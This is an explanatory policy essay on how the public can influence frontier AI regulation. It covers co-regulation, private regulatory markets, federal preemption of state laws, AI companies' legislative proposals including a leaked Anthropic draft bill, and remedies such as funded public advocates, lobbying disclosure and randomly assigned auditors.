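Outsiders can comment on the rules of FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the drafts. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself. A law that set up a similar arrangement for AI would need to give the public supervisor the same power, because a supervisor that can only accept or reject drafts cannot make an industry body address a subject it prefers to avoid. SAFA, the standards body that three labs are planning, would have no public supervisor.

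Co-regulation can fail even when the supervisor has strong formal powers. If the industry body employs 200 engineers and the supervisor employs four, the supervisor will approve most of what it receives. Outsiders could detect this by comparing the industry body's drafts with the approved rules. If the two never differ, either the drafts needed no changes or the supervisor is not checking them.

### Private regulators with a public licence

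Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, see a weakness in government rules and another in industry ones. Legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, which they call a technical deficit. Industry standards leave value judgements to people who don't answer to voters, which they call a democratic deficit. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) They propose a market in regulation:

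1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which banks' systems approve fraudulent payments.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome.
3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. It audits the regulators to check that they still meet the goal.

The public could have a say when the government sets the outcome, which is largely a question of values, while specialists work out the methods. In 2023 Eric Schmidt wanted the companies to set the boundaries, but by January 2024 he was calling for a market in AI testing companies.

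The scheme depends on measuring outcomes, which works for fraud because fraud is common, but works badly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose a lax regulator lets its clients run a 1 in 50 chance of a catastrophe every year. It would still have about a 90% chance of going five years without one (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), and the government would probably renew its licence. Companies would also have a reason to choose that regulator if it was cheaper.

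*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), published before Ball joined OpenAI, proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify labs that choose to take part. Certified labs would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball expects a single government regulator to adapt too slowly and wants several private bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

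This plan would encourage labs to join by limiting when victims of misuse can sue them. If a fraudster used a certified lab's chatbot to empty a pensioner's account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but might have no claim against the lab. Ball would leave consumer-protection and civil-rights law in place. A legislature could also require certified labs to pay into a compensation fund.

### Having a say under each arrangement

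The entries describe typical designs, and a particular bill may do better or worse.

| | Agency statute | Transparency law | Co-regulation | Private governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the agenda | Through legislators, then through the agency | Through legislators, mostly on what labs disclose | The industry body chooses, unless the supervisor can order a rule | Legislators set goals, and private regulators choose methods |
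| Take part | Comments on bills and draft rules | Comments on the bill, but not on a lab's framework | Comments to the supervisor, where the law requires them | Only if the licence requires it |
| Get information | The agency can demand it and may publish some | Anyone can read the frameworks, apart from redactions | The supervisor sees more than the public | Much of it may stay between the lab and its regulator |
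| Influence the result | The agency has to consider comments | Through publicity or a stricter law later | The supervisor can reject or change a rule | Legislators can change the goals |
| Contest it | Complaints, and lawsuits against the agency | Often only a state official can sue | Appeals, mainly for member firms | Ball's version rules out some lawsuits |

### Existing law and the FTC investigation

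Dickinson (2026) argues against most AI statutes in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson contends that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need, that large companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them, and that judges can apply old principles of contract, compensation and crime to new technology case by case.

A person who has suffered harm can sue without an invitation from a lab or an agency, and an American court can order the company to hand over documents. The public often lacks these options under the other arrangements. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and costs more than most people can afford.

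An agency can use existing law on the public's behalf. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so Congress did not have to pass an AI law first. That power could also give some voluntary commitments legal force, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers. However, a lab's lawyers may respond by making its promises vaguer.

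Anyone can complain to the FTC, but the agency does not resolve individual disputes and keeps most investigations confidential. It normally publishes settlement terms for 30 days of comment, when a citizens' group could ask for an outside audit. Dickinson also warns that governments may enforce rules selectively. The Trump administration had already fought Anthropic in court over military use, so some people will suspect retaliation. The subpoena to OpenAI is some evidence against that, but outsiders cannot judge the FTC's reasons until it publishes its findings.

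### Whether Congress should override state laws

States passed the first American laws on frontier AI, so overriding them would take decisions away from the legislatures where people have had the most influence. The Senate rejected a ten-year block on state AI laws in July 2025, but Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump signed an order against state AI laws the following month. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). Congress can override state laws within its constitutional powers, so the dispute has moved to federal bills.

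In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released draft AI legislation that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as part of that wider plan. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Publishing the draft first gave outsiders time to object before the bill appeared.

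A federal law can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose Congress gives labs 15 days to report an incident. If this were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If it were a ceiling, it would override New York's deadline, and New Yorkers who wanted it back would have to persuade Congress.

Supporters of a ceiling also have a democratic argument. A lab usually trains one model for the whole country, so California legislators in effect make rules for people in Ohio who cannot vote for them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, also finds that governments disagree on basic definitions and on whom to cover. But it describes states as laboratories, and a ceiling would stop them from experimenting. A compromise would override state laws only on subjects that the federal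 law actually regulates, and only for a fixed period, so Congress would have to revisit the question.

The midterms have not settled the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard has become possible. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) points out that the president could veto any bill, and sees that as an opportunity for light regulation.

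### What the companies ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers. The last column below adds the question of public access to the paper's findings. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models.

| Company | What it asks for | Where the public could enter |
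|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Congress, then the agency's rulemaking |
| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI, and state laws that lead towards a national standard | State legislatures, especially on child safety, energy and education |
| Google | The Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and government would supervise | Comments to the supervisor, if the law required them |
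| Microsoft (2023) | Licences for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Licensing hearings, if the law provided them |
| Meta | No review before release, but early government access to partly trained models and company engineers | Only elections |

OpenAI's plan would help the mother more than Anthropic's. Diet advice for teenagers is a matter of child safety, so she could take it to her state legislature, whereas an agency that looks for catastrophic risks would have no reason to consider it. But OpenAI does not say whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, so someone who fears a catastrophic model would learn less about who could stop it from OpenAI's plan than from Anthropic's.

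Under Google's plan, developers would themselves certify any significantly more capable model to FARO before releasing it. Established audit firms would check developers every year, at first mainly on whether they had followed their own processes, so a lab that carefully followed a bad process could pass. Google also wants three procedural protections for audited companies. Legislators could ask for matching protections for outsiders, such as a right to see the audit's conclusions and to object to a certificate.

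One technical advantage of Meta's proposal is that officials might find a dangerous ability while the lab can still easily change the model. But the exchange would be between Meta and the government. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month", and avoiding such delays would also leave little time for anyone else to comment.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies separately asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace about six weeks later. This timing is consistent with staff having helped put pacing on the agenda, but that summer's incidents with AI models could explain both the letter and Amodei's call. Employees have a stake in the industry, so their letter is not evidence of what the public wants.

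In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the call into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. The limit on self-improvement might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

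A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough for a public comment period, but people could use it only if the lab had to publish what the new model can do and what it will help to build. Otherwise, the evaluators and officials would be the only outsiders able to respond. An aide drafting the bill could add this publication requirement in one sentence.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated in private

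A company's draft bill can differ from its essays. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic said the draft reflected the proposals it had argued for since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In June, however, the company had asked for an agency with power to block a dangerous release, while under the draft the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block one.

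*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not block a model that was likely to injure 45 people and cause $900 million of damage.

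Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standard. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". The draft would direct the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving it on sale. It would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic had supported all three laws, as Amodei wrote in June.

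One argument for involving a court is that a president could misuse a power to block models, and Anthropic had reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Defense Department. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that the government would be too weak to enforce them against everyone. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research.

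The public could not read the text until Politico published it on 16 October. By 20 October, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the section on state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough". The wording, the objections and the promise are all on record, so this is good evidence that outsiders influenced the draft. But they needed a leak to do so, and most of the critics whom reporters quoted were specialists. An aide should now check whether the revised text keeps the promise.

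### Whether the companies' plans amount to capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. The charge also comes from the left. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

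Congress has not enacted the plan, so these critics have shown a motive for regulatory capture but not capture itself. Until Congress does, a reporter can accurately write that the plan might benefit Anthropic, and then look for the provisions that would do so.

Safety advocates thought the October draft was too weak to restrain a large lab, while Sacks thought it was too broad because it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI and eventually cover most start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Both criticisms could be right. If an audit costs $2 million, it will barely affect a lab with billions in revenue, but a start-up with $10 million may close. A law that combined cheap, undemanding audits for large labs with paperwork that small companies couldn't afford would benefit the large labs.

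The charge of capture can also protect the companies that make it or benefit from it. Someone who opposes every rule can make the charge against any law a lab supports. Asking the critic which change would fix the problem helps separate this tactic from a real warning. Raising the threshold would answer Sacks's stated objection, and licensing the evaluators would answer Bullock's. A critic who would accept no version of the law is objecting to regulation itself.

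### Slow legislatures and private bargains

Legislatures often move too slowly for frontier AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has also written that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). California was faster, adopting SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. Part of the delay in Washington is therefore political, and a company that lobbies against bills has a weak case for governing itself on the grounds that none has passed.

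Some elected officials think labs should act first. A letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asks all frontier labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI that outsiders could verify, though it says this should not replace government action. Such a framework may be sensible in an emergency. But the labs would negotiate it among themselves, and nobody who disliked the result could vote against it or appeal. It would help if the framework expired on a set date unless a legislature adopted it.

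Governments can also exclude the public by dealing directly with companies or with each other. The White House reached its accord with six companies without asking for public comment. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

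That order makes sense because a British law cannot control a model that an American lab trains in Texas. But a bill would usually go to a Commons committee that accepts written evidence from anyone, and MPs would vote on each stage. Diplomats could settle the compact without public evidence or a vote by MPs. A campaign group could ask the government to publish its negotiating aims and invite comments before the summit, while they might still affect the outcome.

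Voters can remove Burnham or the members of Congress who let a bill die, but they can't remove a lab's board or a private regulator that loses interest in a problem. Few people will choose a government because of its incident-reporting rules, though, so the details of a law matter almost as much as who passes it.

### Remedies to write into a law

A legislature could improve any of the four arrangements by adding staff, advocates, records, audits or duties to reply. Each has a cost.

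An agency with its own technical staff can check what a lab tells it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway. Suppose evaluations take six weeks, CAISI can do one at a time, and five labs each release a model every three months. CAISI would finish eight or nine of the 20 evaluations needed each year, and more than half the models would reach customers unevaluated. Tripling the staff might do more for the public than a stricter rule. A fee on labs could pay for the extra staff, as drug companies' fees help to pay for the US Food and Drug Administration, but the legislature should set the fee in advance so that a lab cannot punish a critical report by paying less.

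Agency staff may still overlook people outside the agency. A funded public advocate could read confidential evidence, question a lab at hearings and appeal against decisions, as consumer advocates do when American electricity companies ask to raise prices. California also pays outside groups that contribute substantially to decisions about its utilities. Similar payments in AI regulation could let a charity take part when it couldn't otherwise spare its one policy officer. But a public advocate has to decide what the public wants, and a former lab lawyer might decide differently from a nurse. Regular mini-publics could set the advocate's priorities.

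A cheaper option is for officials to disclose whom they met, on which bill, and any text the visitor supplied. Under such a rule, people could have read Anthropic's draft when congressional offices received it, without waiting for a leak. Some lobbying would move to private dinners or to think tanks that companies fund, so the rule should cover documents no matter who delivers them. Legislators may need some advice to stay confidential, such as advice on security flaws, and could publish a summary of it instead.

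An audit's independence depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. Anthropic's policy framework proposes assigning auditors at random, which would stop a lab from hiring the most lenient firm. Labs could pay into a common fund that the agency uses to pay the auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. In either case, the law should specify which conclusions the auditor must publish, so that the audit informs people outside the lab and the agency.

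A duty to answer comments would have helped the Colombians whose government published its AI roadmap six days after comments closed. An agency could group similar comments, state what it changed and give a reason for each major suggestion it rejected. It should also say what it will do if someone uses a chatbot to produce thousands of letters. Grouping them by argument would keep repeated arguments from being counted as separate ones.

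Dickinson raises the best objection to adding such duties. American agencies already face so many procedural steps that they often issue informal guidance instead of formal rules, which gives the public less say. A new duty to reply could make this more common. For urgent risks, an agency could issue a temporary rule at once and take comments while it applies. The rule would expire after a year unless the agency had answered the comments and given reasons for keeping it.
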